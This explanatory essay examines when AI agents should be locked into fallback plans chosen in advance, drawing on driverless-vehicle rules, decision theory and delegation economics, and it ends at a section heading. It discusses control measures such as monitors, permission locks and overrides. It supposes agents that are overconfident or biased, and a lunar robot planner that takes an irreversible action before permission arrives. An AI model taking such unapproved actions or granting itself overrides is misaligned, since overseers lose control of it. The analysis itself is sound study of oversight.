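# When an AI agent should be locked into fallback plans chosen in advance

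## What is a locked fallback plan?

A locked fallback plan is a response that people choose in advance for an AI agent to carry out when its normal way of working fails or when they no longer trust it. The agent may not replace this response with one of its own. The practice is older than today's AI. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in space. A robot runs procedures that engineers checked before launch, and when those procedures don't cover a fault, it goes into a safe hold and waits for instructions from Earth.

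*Agent*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as "a program acting on behalf of a person or organization". That person or organisation is the agent's principal, and sets its limits. NIST's *Agentic AI* describes current systems as ones that make decisions independently, learn from interactions and adapt to changing environments. Ordinary software that hits an error does whatever its programmers wrote for that error, or crashes. An agent built on a large language model can read the error message, guess at the cause and try a repair that nobody wrote down, so its principal has to decide whether to allow that.

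An AI agent might be looking after a company's servers overnight when an alarm goes off because one in five requests to the customer database is failing. The agent has administrator rights, so it could restart the database, delete old files in case the disk is full, restore the previous evening's backup or wake an engineer. A restart might fix the problem in a minute. Restoring the backup might also fix it, but would erase every order placed since the backup ran.

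A driverless car carrying a passenger might lose its data link to the remote staff who advise it in unusual situations. It could then stop where it is, pull over at the next gap, drive on to a car park or finish the trip.

### A plan as a function

A contingency plan is a function $\pi: C \to A$, where $C$ is the set of conditions its writers foresaw and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. It assigns one action $\pi(c)$ to each condition $c$ in $C$. For example, the server agent's plan might require it to make the database read-only (customers can view data but not change it) and page the engineer on call if more than 5% of requests fail for two minutes.

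Most useful plans have several steps, because an action can succeed or fail and the next step depends on the outcome. Researchers in automated planning therefore treat the plan as a graph. In *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), each node stands for an action, and each edge leaving it stands for a possible outcome and leads to the next node. An agent that follows such a graph has nothing left to decide. It performs the action, checks which outcome occurred and moves along that edge. For example, if the switch to read-only works, the server agent pages the engineer. If the switch fails, it cuts off outside traffic and then pages the engineer.

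*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) uses a tree instead, with observations on the edges, and gives an exact test of whether a plan works. Let $\varphi_I$ be a formula for the states the world might be in at the start, and $G$ the goal. A tree $\tau$ is a solution if $\tau(s) \models G$ for every $s \models \varphi_I$, meaning that following the tree achieves the goal from every starting state the formula allows. The guarantee does not cover starting states that $\varphi_I$ leaves out.

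A fallback plan is the part of a contingency plan that deals with failure or lost trust. A car that takes another road because the usual one is closed is following a contingency plan but not a fallback plan, because it is still driving normally.

### Retries, spares and fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, distinguishes fallbacks from three other responses to failure that are easy to confuse with them. A retry performs the failed activity again. A proactive retry performs it several times in parallel and uses whichever finishes first. A failover performs the same activity on another copy of the equipment. A fallback uses a different mechanism.

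When a database query fails, the server agent can send it again (a retry), send it to an identical database on another machine (a failover), or serve customers a saved copy of yesterday's pages (a fallback). For the car, reconnecting is a retry, switching to a second mobile network is a failover, and pulling over is a fallback.

The distinction matters because a retry or a failover keeps the system doing something it does all day, while a fallback switches it to a method that it seldom uses and that is usually worse. Gabrielson's example is an airport whose display boards go dark, so staff write the flights on whiteboards. Passengers can still find their gates, but the whiteboards are hard to read and update. If a fallback had no drawbacks, its owners would use it all the time. Amazon almost never builds fallbacks into its services, on the grounds that they are hard to test and can make an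 outage worse.

Gabrielson's definition assumes that the fallback achieves the same result by other means. Many fallbacks for agents instead put the system in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing further harm. For example, a car that pulls over does not complete the trip, and a database in read-only mode cannot record new orders.

### Trigger, action, lock and override

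A fallback has four parts. The trigger is the condition that starts it, and the action is what the agent then does. The lock is whatever stops the agent from substituting a response of its own. An override is a decision, by a person or another system, to suspend the lock in a particular case. The principal can fix each part in advance or leave it open, independently of the rest. For the server agent the alternatives might look like this:

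| Part | Fixed in advance | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | More than 5% of requests fail for two minutes | The agent judges that something is seriously wrong |
| Action | Make the database read-only and page the engineer on call | Limit the damage |
| Lock | The alarm cancels the agent's administrator rights | The agent's instructions ask it to keep to the plan |
| Override | The engineer on call can restore the rights with a logged command | Whoever is awake decides |

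A principal who fixes only some parts of the plan may constrain the agent less than it appears. If the action is fixed but the trigger is open, the agent keeps a good deal of freedom, because the plan starts only when the agent declares an emergency. This is worst when the agent's own judgement is in doubt, so designers often give the trigger to a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the agent. If the trigger is fixed but the action is open, people know when the agent will change course but not what it will do. Removing the agent's permissions is also a stronger lock than giving it a written instruction, which it can disregard. The plan isn't locked if the agent can grant itself an override.

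Standards for automated driving define what triggers a fallback and what happens next. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy, gives the definition from the technical specification ISO/TS 14812:2022. The fallback starts when the vehicle goes outside its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions that its makers designed it for) or when a failure affects its ability to drive. Either a person then takes over the driving or the automated system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a car that cannot continue its trip. The vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, adds two triggers, mechanical breakdown and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The ISO definition does not include a lock or an override.

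Companies have made their own choices about overrides. Early in 2026, seven developers of driverless vehicles answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, allows no remote driving. Its staff can only make suggestions, which the truck follows only if it can do so safely. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder, but the company wrote in February that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla goes furthest by letting remote operators drive the car directly as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

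### From full discretion to a single response

Discretion is the range of actions the agent may choose from by its own judgement. Let $D(c)$ be the set of actions the principal permits once trigger condition $c$ holds. Under full discretion $D(c) = A$, so the server agent may do anything its access allows. A menu is a smaller set with at least two actions. For example, the agent may choose whether to restart the database, make it read-only or page the engineer. With no discretion, $D(c)$ contains only one action.

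Counting the actions in a plan can mislead, though, because a single entry may be vague. "Pull over" counts as one action, but it lets the car choose any kerb or lay-by within reach. The letters to Markey show how much latitude the wording can leave. If Nuro's vehicle loses its connection completely, it automatically comes to a safe state. Motional's moves to a safe position, or keeps the one it has, and makes a controlled stop suited to the road and its surroundings. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Zoox wrote that its vehicle can operate fully without the link, including pulling over by itself. Aurora described a related case, in which nobody answers the truck's request for help and it makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. A passenger could not tell from any of these answers where the vehicle would stop. Each answer is only a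 sentence or two written for a politician, however, and the companies' engineering may be more alike than their wording suggests.

California requires makers of driverless vehicles to write a fallback plan but leaves its content largely to them. The state approved the rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The text, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires the maker of a car with no driver to monitor the data link continuously, with a redundant network, and to describe what the vehicle can do if the link fails or degrades. The maker must also describe how it will deal with a vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition, including which staff are responsible for what. For a vehicle outside its operational design domain,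 the rules list possible reactions: a human driver or remote driver takes over, remote staff ask the system to reach a minimal risk condition, the system does so by itself, the car moves clear of the traffic lanes, or it continues to a place where it can stop safely. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and the maker may leave the car a wide choice of reactions or none.

Even the end state is loosely defined. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats the definition in SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation: a condition to which a user or the system may bring the vehicle "to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The definition doesn't specify how far the risk must fall. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith reports that he pushed for four years for a minimum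 standard, and regrets that "minimal" may soon become "mitigated". That change was already under way in the drafting of international rules, where a proposed amendment of 15 May 2026 used the phrase "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A month later, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

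A principal can choose different points on the range for different actions. Huang and colleagues let a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) plan repairs for a lunar robot, and divide the robot's actions by whether it can undo them. The robot carries out reversible actions on the model's assumptions, because a mistake there only wastes time. It carries out an irreversible action only after verifying every precondition, which in some cases includes permission from Earth.

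### Why novelty is the difficulty

A plan covers only the situations its writers could describe. They can't cover everything, partly because there are too many situations. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a server room combine into $2^{20}$ situations, about a million, and *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* uses planning during execution because complete plans can be "prohibitively large". The writers will also leave out some facts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a power unit that trips at an uncrewed base on the Moon. The standard procedure is to reset it, but a module inside has failed, so it trips again. The inventory shows a spare, but it is unusable. Good modules sit in a neighbouring unit that is live, and pulling one out would permanently damage its connector. None of these problems is unusual on its own, but nobody had written a procedure for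 the combination. The robot with pre-written procedures resets the unit three times, then stops and waits. A planner free to act on its own assumptions pulls a module from the live unit before Earth has replied, and Earth then refuses permission.

Authors can make a plan cover every condition by adding a last entry: in any other case, stop and call for help. But they have to choose that action without knowing the situation in which the agent will use it. Whether stopping is harmless depends on where the agent is. A robot on the Moon can usually wait, but a car that stops in an intersection, as Waymo's cars appeared to do during a power cut in San Francisco, is a hazard.

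People can read a fixed fallback plan and object to it before anything goes wrong, and they can know afterwards who approved it. They can do none of this with a response that the agent works out during an incident, though that response may be the only one that fits the problem. When should a principal bind an agent to a response chosen before anyone knows what the problem will be, and how strictly?

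## When does giving up later choices help a single decision-maker?

A lock never helps a decision-maker who is certain to learn correctly and then choose correctly. This follows from the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision if the agent uses the information properly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

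### Why free information can't hurt

Suppose an agent can either choose an action from $A$ now, or first find out which of several results $E_1, \dots, E_n$ is true and then choose. Let $U(a \mid E_k)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ given result $E_k$. If the agent chooses now, the best it can expect is

$$\max_{a \in A} \sum_k P(E_k)\, U(a \mid E_k).$$

If it finds out first, it can pick the best action for each result, and it expects

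$$\sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_{a \in A} U(a \mid E_k).$$

The second quantity can't be smaller than the first. The action that looks best now will still be available after the agent sees the result, so the best action at that point is at least as good. This holds for every result, so it holds on average. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the first quantity as the maximum of an average and the second as an average of maxima. They are equal only when a single action is best whatever the result.

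Locking the agent into one action moves it from the second quantity back to the first, and it loses the difference. Making the plan conditional on the evidence can recover some of this loss. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* draws the same distinction for economic policy, where a rule may require one course of action in all circumstances or different predetermined responses to different circumstances. If the plan specifies the best action for $E_k$, the locked agent loses nothing when $E_k$ occurs, and it loses only on evidence that the plan doesn't cover.

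Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem can hold even in situations nobody imagined, where nobody could have listed what the agent might learn, as long as the agent now trusts the beliefs it will have afterwards. For example, it must now think that, if it later becomes 90% sure that someone is attacking the server, the chance of an attack will be 90%. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) puts the theorem in similar terms, as a Bayesian agent trusting a better-informed version of itself. So novelty is a reason to lock an agent only if the principal also has some reason to distrust the beliefs the agent will form in the new situation.

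The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly and then pick the best action. Skyrms imagines two cases that break this assumption: a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly and then picks the worst option. Getting the information must also leave the situation unchanged. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, and that its preferences must be consistent over time.

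### An alarm with two causes

Suppose again that the overnight server agent gets an alarm, this time with only two possible causes. The disk is full with probability 0.8, and someone is attacking the server with probability 0.2. The agent can shut the server down, which means a loss of 10 in either case, or delete old files to clear space. Deleting files leads to no loss if the disk is full, but a loss of 100 if the server is under attack, because the attacker can carry on.

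If the agent has to respond to every alarm the same way, the average loss is $0.2 \times 100 = 20$ for clearing space and 10 for shutting down, so the best fixed plan is to shut down. An agent that always diagnosed the cause correctly would shut down only under attack, with an average loss of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Locking that agent into the fixed plan would increase its average loss by 8 per alarm.

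Now let $e$ be the probability that the agent mistakes an attack for a full disk, and assume it never makes the opposite mistake. Its average cost is

$$0.2\,[(1-e)\times 10 + e \times 100] = 2 + 18e.$$

This exceeds 10 when $e > 8/18$, or about 0.44, so the agent could miss two attacks in five and still do better than the lock. But if a missed attack costs 1,000, the average becomes $2 + 198e$, and the lock does better once $e$ passes 0.04. In the first case, if the agent raises false alarms, shutting down needlessly for a quarter of full disks, its average cost rises by 2 and the threshold drops from 0.44 to 0.33.

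The threshold also depends on how common attacks are. With no false alarms, a lock on shutting down beats the agent's own judgement when its error rate exceeds these values:

| Probability that the alarm means an attack | Missed attack costs 100 | Missed attack costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | never | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | never | 0.19 |

A plan can therefore go out of date when conditions change. If the share of alarms that are real attacks falls from one in five to one in twenty, and each missed attack means a loss of 100, then even an unlocked agent that misses every attack does better than one locked into the plan.

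### Why the agent's self-knowledge matters

None of this yet shows that a lock is useful, because an agent that knew its own error rate would allow for it. When its diagnosis is "full disk", the probability of an attack is still

$$\frac{0.2e}{0.8 + 0.2e}.$$

The expected cost of clearing space is 100 times this, which exceeds 10 exactly when $e > 0.44$. Above that rate, the agent would ignore its diagnosis and shut down without being forced to. Its average cost would be the lower of $2 + 18e$ and 10, and a lock could not reduce it further.

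The lock helps when the agent is overconfident. Suppose the agent thinks it misses one attack in ten but really misses six. It trusts its diagnosis and clears space, at an average cost of 12.8, so the lock would save 2.8 per alarm. The principal could instead tell the agent its true error rate, which would again make the lock unnecessary if the agent believed it and acted on it.

The lock also helps when the agent's aims differ from the principal's. An agent that cares mostly about keeping the server running might treat a successful attack as a loss of 5 rather than 100. It would then clear space even if it were certain of an attack, so better diagnosis would not help. The principal would lose an average of 20 per alarm, compared with 10 under the lock.

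The principal may not know which kind of agent it has, and the two possible mistakes can lead to very different losses. In this example, a needless lock loses at most 8 per alarm. Leaving out a needed lock loses up to 10 if a missed attack means a loss of 100, and up to 190 if it means a loss of 1,000. So even a modest suspicion that the agent is overconfident might justify a lock where the worst case is very bad, but it would not justify one on ordinary repairs.

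### When the agent can't put a number on the odds

The server calculation requires knowing how likely an attack is. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may only be able to narrow a probability to a range. One cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst expected result across that range is best. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs.

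For example, suppose someone offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that pays 3 for heads and loses 1 for tails. The expected gain is 1, so the agent accepts. Now suppose that before it can accept, the agent learns for free whether the coin "matches" a fact about which it has no idea, such as whether a certain stranger owns a bicycle. Heads matches yes, and tails matches no. If they match, the chance of heads is now the chance that the stranger owns a bicycle, which for all the agent knows is anywhere from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the chance of heads is just as uncertain. Either way, in the worst case the bet now loses 1 for certain, so the agent turns it down and gains nothing.

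This agent has made no mistake by its own standards, yet it would have done better with a lock that made it take the bet. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that free information can hurt the agent if it must act on the signal, but not if it can adopt a policy of ignoring it. How seriously to take this result depends on how an agent with vague beliefs should reason about a series of decisions, which Bradley and Steele acknowledge is disputed. Some will see the result as an argument for locks in unfamiliar situations, and others as an argument against the agent's cautious decision rule.

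### Preferences that change with time

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied people who would disobey their own plans even if everything turned out as they expected. He supposed that a person gives a pleasure $d$ days away a weight $\lambda(d)$. The person will stick to the original plan only if $\lambda(d) = k^d$ for some constant $k$, so that the weight falls by the same proportion with each further day. With any other pattern, the person may later prefer a different plan, which economists call time inconsistency.

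Suppose the server agent has to install a security patch. Installing it causes downtime worth $-6$ that day and brings a benefit worth 10 the next day. Let $\lambda(d) = 1/(1+d)$, so that the weights are 1 today, 1/2 tomorrow and 1/3 the day after. Today, the agent values installing the patch tomorrow at $-6/2 + 10/3 \approx 0.33$, so it plans to do so. When tomorrow comes, it values installing the patch that day at $-6 + 10/2 = -1$, so it puts it off, even though it has learned nothing new. It can keep doing this forever.

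Strotz described two remedies. One is precommitment, in which people remove or penalize their later options. Strotz, for example, took a nine-month academic salary in twelve payments and gave up the interest. The other is consistent planning, in which people accept that they will disobey some plans and choose the best plan they will actually follow. Precommitment works better when the future is certain. Strotz easily found examples, from insurance policies to joining the army, and thought that uncertainty kept it from being even more common. People don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up, so they are also willing to pay to keep their options open.

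In the best-known example of precommitment, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster built a general account on this story. As Verbeek (2007) reports it in *Rational Self-Commitment*, agents bind themselves by acting now to reduce their later alternatives, if that is easier than resisting those alternatives would be. But Verbeek points out that expecting to change your mind is not always a reason to prevent it. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive can predict from watching older boys that he will come round. He has no reason to swear off girls for life, because what is good for him will have changed. Ulysses has a reason to bind himself because he distrusts the judgement he will have when he hears the song. A principal who expects an agent to depart from its plan likewise has to ask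 whether the agent will have learned something or gone wrong.

A principal also differs from Ulysses in that it binds someone else. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, came to doubt that constitutions are mainly a way for societies to bind themselves, influenced by the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try to bind only others. Even Ulysses restricted others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. A principal doesn't have to persuade the agent that the lock is good for it, but is less likely than Ulysses to know what the lock will prevent, because Ulysses was predicting his own behaviour.

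*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a form of time inconsistency in which nobody's preferences change. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build the houses. If the government could bind itself to refuse protection, they would build elsewhere. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, everyone could use it more cheaply without a patent, but inventors who expected to lose their patents would invent less. In both cases, people's expectations of the later decision affect what they do earlier, and a policymaker who takes the present situation as given ignores that effect.

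Kydland and Prescott stress that their result depends on other people's expectations and would not hold in a game against nature. Expectations about how the server agent will respond don't affect whether a disk fills up, so their argument gives no reason to lock the agent into a fallback plan for disk faults. An attacker may well anticipate the agent's response, but that case involves a second decision-maker.

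An agent can get into trouble even if its preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to go up, and he ends in agony that he wouldn't have accepted for any amount of money. An agent repairing a server might likewise prefer one more attempt to calling an engineer, since another minute of downtime hardly matters, and still be trying hours later. A lock that stops it after ten minutes would prevent this. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that a prior plan isn't strictly necessary, because the agent only has to stop at some acceptable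 point, and there are many. That is true of an agent that can be relied on to stop, but the self-torturer prefers to continue at every step.

### Decisions that take too long

Good's theorem applies to information that takes no time or other resources to get, but diagnosis takes time. Wheeler, a philosopher, uses the term Bayesian lore for the received view that supposed exceptions to the theorem are really cases where learning uses resources the calculation left out. Once the calculation includes those resources, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off between making a better choice and using fewer resources to make it.

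In the server example, suppose that each minute of diagnosis adds 5 to the loss if there is an attack and nothing if the disk is full, for an average of 1 per minute. Even a perfect diagnosis is then worse than an immediate shutdown if it takes more than eight minutes. For an agent that misses one attack in five, the limit is 4.4 minutes. An agent that knew how long its diagnosis would take could work this out and shut down at once, but working it out also takes time, and so would deciding whether to work it out. A plan made the week before avoids these delays because the thinking was done when taking time did no harm.

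This is a reason to prepare a plan, but only sometimes a reason to lock the agent into it. An agent that carries out the prepared plan when the alarm sounds gets the benefit without a lock. The lock helps if the agent would otherwise reconsider the plan during the emergency, which is a real possibility for a system that reasons about whatever situation it is in.

### Can an agent keep to a plan without a lock?

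If a rational agent could simply decide to follow a plan and then follow it, a principal would have less need for locks. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises a difficulty with this idea. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If you pass, you will have the money by morning, and you won't have to drink the toxin to keep it.

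In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you get a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. Most people would accept the illness for the money. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, so you know you won't drink, and it is hard to intend to do what you know you won't do. Kavka concludes that people can't intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them, since an intention has to rest on reasons for the action itself.

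In the story, your son suggests signing a contract that gives all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. That would work, but the billionaire's terms forbid such contracts, as well as hypnotists and hired killers. The puzzle therefore shows that locking in a choice can help even someone who reasons perfectly well. If the contract were allowed, you could collect the million and be ill for only a day.

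The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen deny that you need the contract. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think rationality consists in following the way of deliberating that serves you best overall, rather than choosing the best action at each moment. In the toxin case, people who stick to plans that they did well to adopt get the money, while people who always choose the best action at the moment do badly. Gauthier and McClennen therefore conclude that it is rational to adopt the plan and then drink the toxin, which is known as resolute choice. Many philosophers find this conclusion so implausible that they count it against the theory.

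Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the online forum LessWrong in 2009, leads to the same conclusion by different reasoning. An updateless agent compares whole policies, which specify what it would do for each thing it might observe, by their expected utility under its initial beliefs. It then follows the best policy, even if another action looks better once it has made the observation. The agent drinks the toxin because the policy of drinking brings a million dollars and a day's illness, while the policy of not drinking brings nothing.

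Skyrms and Schwarz both discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem that shows the difference. You can see $1,000 in one box, and a second box is closed. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Before you choose, she offers to let you look inside the closed box, and she took this offer into account when making her prediction. Someone who follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence of, will refuse. If they looked, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, so looking is evidence that the closed box is empty. They therefore turn down free information, contrary to Good's theorem. An updateless agent can look without harm, because it will take only the closed box whatever it sees.

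These theories help less with the server. Nobody there is scanning the agent's intentions or predicting its choice, so the best policy is to make the best response to each diagnosis, and an updateless agent behaves just like the agent in Good's theorem. If it starts with the false belief that the error rate is one in ten, the best policy given that belief is to trust the diagnosis and clear space. Resolute choice has the same limitation, since an overconfident agent may resolve on a bad plan and keep to it. An updateless agent also needs initial beliefs about every situation it could meet, and people who write fallback plans don't have those.

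### The charge of rule worship

Following a plan when you know that something else would be better looks like obeying a rule for its own sake. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this "rule worship" when he criticized moral theories that require people to obey generally useful rules even when breaking one would do more good. Strotz similarly argues that it isn't rational to keep following a spending plan merely because it was best when you made it. By the same reasoning, if shutting down was the right plan last month but clearing space is right tonight, the agent should clear space.

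Gauthier and McClennen would answer that the plan is part of a way of deliberating that does better overall. This argument is persuasive in the toxin case, where the plan earns a million dollars, but weaker where the plan has already produced all its benefits and nobody will ever know whether the agent kept to it.

Verbeek has a reply that fits the server better. The reasons for making a plan need not be reasons for the planned action. People make plans to avoid last-minute mistakes, and because they doubt that they will judge well when the time comes. They don't have to believe that their later judgement will be wrong, only that it might be. On this view, the objection assumes too much when it says that the agent *knows* the plan is worse. Take the overconfident agent that misses six attacks in ten. When it diagnoses a full disk, it is nearly sure that clearing space will do no harm. In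 fact there is a 13% chance of an attack, and clearing space has an expected loss of 13, against 10 for shutting down. The plan to shut down is therefore better, though it seems worse to the agent.

A lock that removes the agent's permissions avoids the philosophical question of why the agent should keep to the plan. Verbeek criticises theories on which a decision makes the alternatives impossible, because they explain why Ulysses can't go to the Sirens but not why he shouldn't. A principal can be satisfied with making the alternatives impossible, since an agent that has lost the ability to delete files does not have to see any reason for shutting down.

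The objection still applies to whoever holds the override. If the engineer on call can see for certain that the disk is full, and nobody doubts the engineer's judgement, leaving the server shut down just to follow the plan loses 10 for no benefit.

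## How much discretion should be left to an agent that is only partly trusted?

A principal can set many limits between a single fixed response and full discretion. Economists call this choice the delegation problem when the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984) is the starting point for this work. Melumad and Shibano's *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991) examines the case in which the principal cannot pay the agent to choose well, which is also the usual case with software.

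### A model with one number to choose

Suppose an AI agent rents extra computing capacity when a website gets busy, in amounts from 0 (none) to 1 (the most the site could need). The agent sees the true need $x$, while the principal knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The principal wants the agent to rent exactly $x$, but the agent prefers $x + b$. It has this bias $b$ because its developers trained it to avoid outages and ignored the bill. If the agent rents $a$, the principal loses $(a-x)^2$ and the agent loses $(a-x-b)^2$, so for each of them, being twice as far from the preferred amount is four times as bad. The principal chooses in advance which amounts to allow, and the agent then picks the one it likes best.

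Under full discretion the agent always rents $x+b$, and the principal loses $b^2$. If the principal instead fixes a single amount, the best choice is the middle of the range, with an expected loss of

$$\int_0^1 \left(\tfrac12 - x\right)^2 dx = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

The principal could also set a cap $k$ and allow anything below it. The agent then rents $x+b$ until it reaches the cap, and $k$ whenever it would like more. The expected loss is

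$$L(k) = \int_0^{k-b} b^2\,dx + \int_{k-b}^1 (k-x)^2\,dx = b^2(k-b) + \frac{b^3 + (1-k)^3}{3}.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the cap $k$ is $b^2 - (1-k)^2$, which is zero at $k = 1-b$. With this cap, the loss is $b^2 - \tfrac43 b^3$ for any $b$ up to 0.5.

| Bias $b$ | Full discretion | One fixed amount | Cap at $1-b$ | Share of cases below the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
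| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0% |

In this model the cap does better than either full discretion or a fixed amount until the bias reaches 0.5, where the agent always hits the cap and so has no discretion left. The advantage is largest at intermediate biases. At $b = 0.1$ the cap is barely better than full discretion, and at $b = 0.4$ it is only 10% better than a fixed amount. A principal that finds caps awkward to build would lose little by allowing full discretion at $b = 0.1$ or fixing the amount at $b = 0.4$.

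To see why the cap works, take $b = 0.2$ and a cap of 0.8. The agent hits the cap whenever the need is above 0.6. The need then averages 0.8, so the cap is the best single amount for those cases. When the need is lower, the agent rents 0.2 too much, but the principal accepts this because the amount still rises and falls with the need. Melumad and Shibano showed that no other fixed list of allowed amounts does better. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved that adding lotteries doesn't help either.

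### Letting the agent only advise

In the same model, a cautious principal who has the agent recommend an amount and a person decide can do worse than one who gives the agent full discretion. An agent that wants more capacity will exaggerate the need, and the person, expecting this, will discount its reports, so some information is lost. Goltsman and colleagues show that if the person remains free to ignore the advice, the expected loss is at least $b(1-b)/3$, even with a neutral mediator passing messages. At $b = 0.2$ this minimum is 0.053, compared with 0.040 under full discretion and 0.029 under the cap. Full discretion beats advice whenever $b$ is below 0.25, and the cap beats advice whenever $b$ is below 0.5.

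This result depends on the agent slanting its reports to get the decision it wants. An AI agent might rent too much when left alone but still report the need accurately when asked. A person who decided based on its report would then lose nothing. So whether a person should make the decision depends partly on whether the agent's reports have the same bias as its actions.

### Minimum rules

A cap on one thing is often a minimum for another, as when a person divides an income between spending and saving. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) study this choice in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. The person chooses spending $c$ and saving $s$ after learning how pressing today's needs are, represented by a number $\theta$. Before learning $\theta$, the person wants the eventual choice to maximise $\theta U(c) + W(s)$, where $U$ and $W$ are the values of spending and saving. After learning it, the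 person instead maximises $\theta U(c) + \beta W(s)$, with $\beta$ below 1, and so spends too much. Strotz described the same time inconsistency, but here the person also learns something useful by waiting.

A person with need $\theta$ chooses as if the need were $\theta/\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.8$ and needs range from 0.5 to 1.5. Someone with a need of 1 then spends like someone with a need of 1.25. Above 1.2, the person spends as if the need were greater than 1.5, which never happens, so no real need could justify that spending. There is no point in allowing any choice up there. The best minimum binds even earlier, from the need $\theta_p$ at which

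$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p].$$

If all needs from 0.5 to 1.5 are equally likely, this gives $\theta_p = 1$, so the minimum binds half the time. As with the cap on capacity, the people it binds all get the amount that suits the group's average need. The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

Amador and colleagues prove that some minimum is always part of the best rule. It is the whole of the best rule, with complete freedom above it, exactly when

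$$G(\theta) = F(\theta) + (1-\beta)\,\theta f(\theta)$$

increases up to $\theta_p$. Here $F(\theta)$ is the probability that the need is at most $\theta$, and $f$ is the density. The condition fails if greater needs become rare too quickly. With $\beta = 0.8$, a 1% increase in the need may reduce the density by up to 6%. If the density falls faster than that, the principal does better by also removing some options in the middle. People who would have chosen them move to one end of the gap or the other, and since most of them were near the lower end, more of them cut their spending than raise it.

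A rule of this kind might require a server agent to keep at least three days of backups but otherwise let it manage the disk as it likes. The theory supports such a rule if the agent errs in a known direction, here towards deleting too much. The same model covers governments that overspend, with a spending cap in place of minimum savings. Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe reached a similar answer for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005). A central bank knows things about the economy that the public doesn't, but is tempted to stimulate it with surprise inflation. The best rule in their model is a cap on inflation. The bank should have less discretion as the temptation grows relative to the value of its private information, and none if the temptation is severe and the information unimportant.

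### When a cap is the wrong shape

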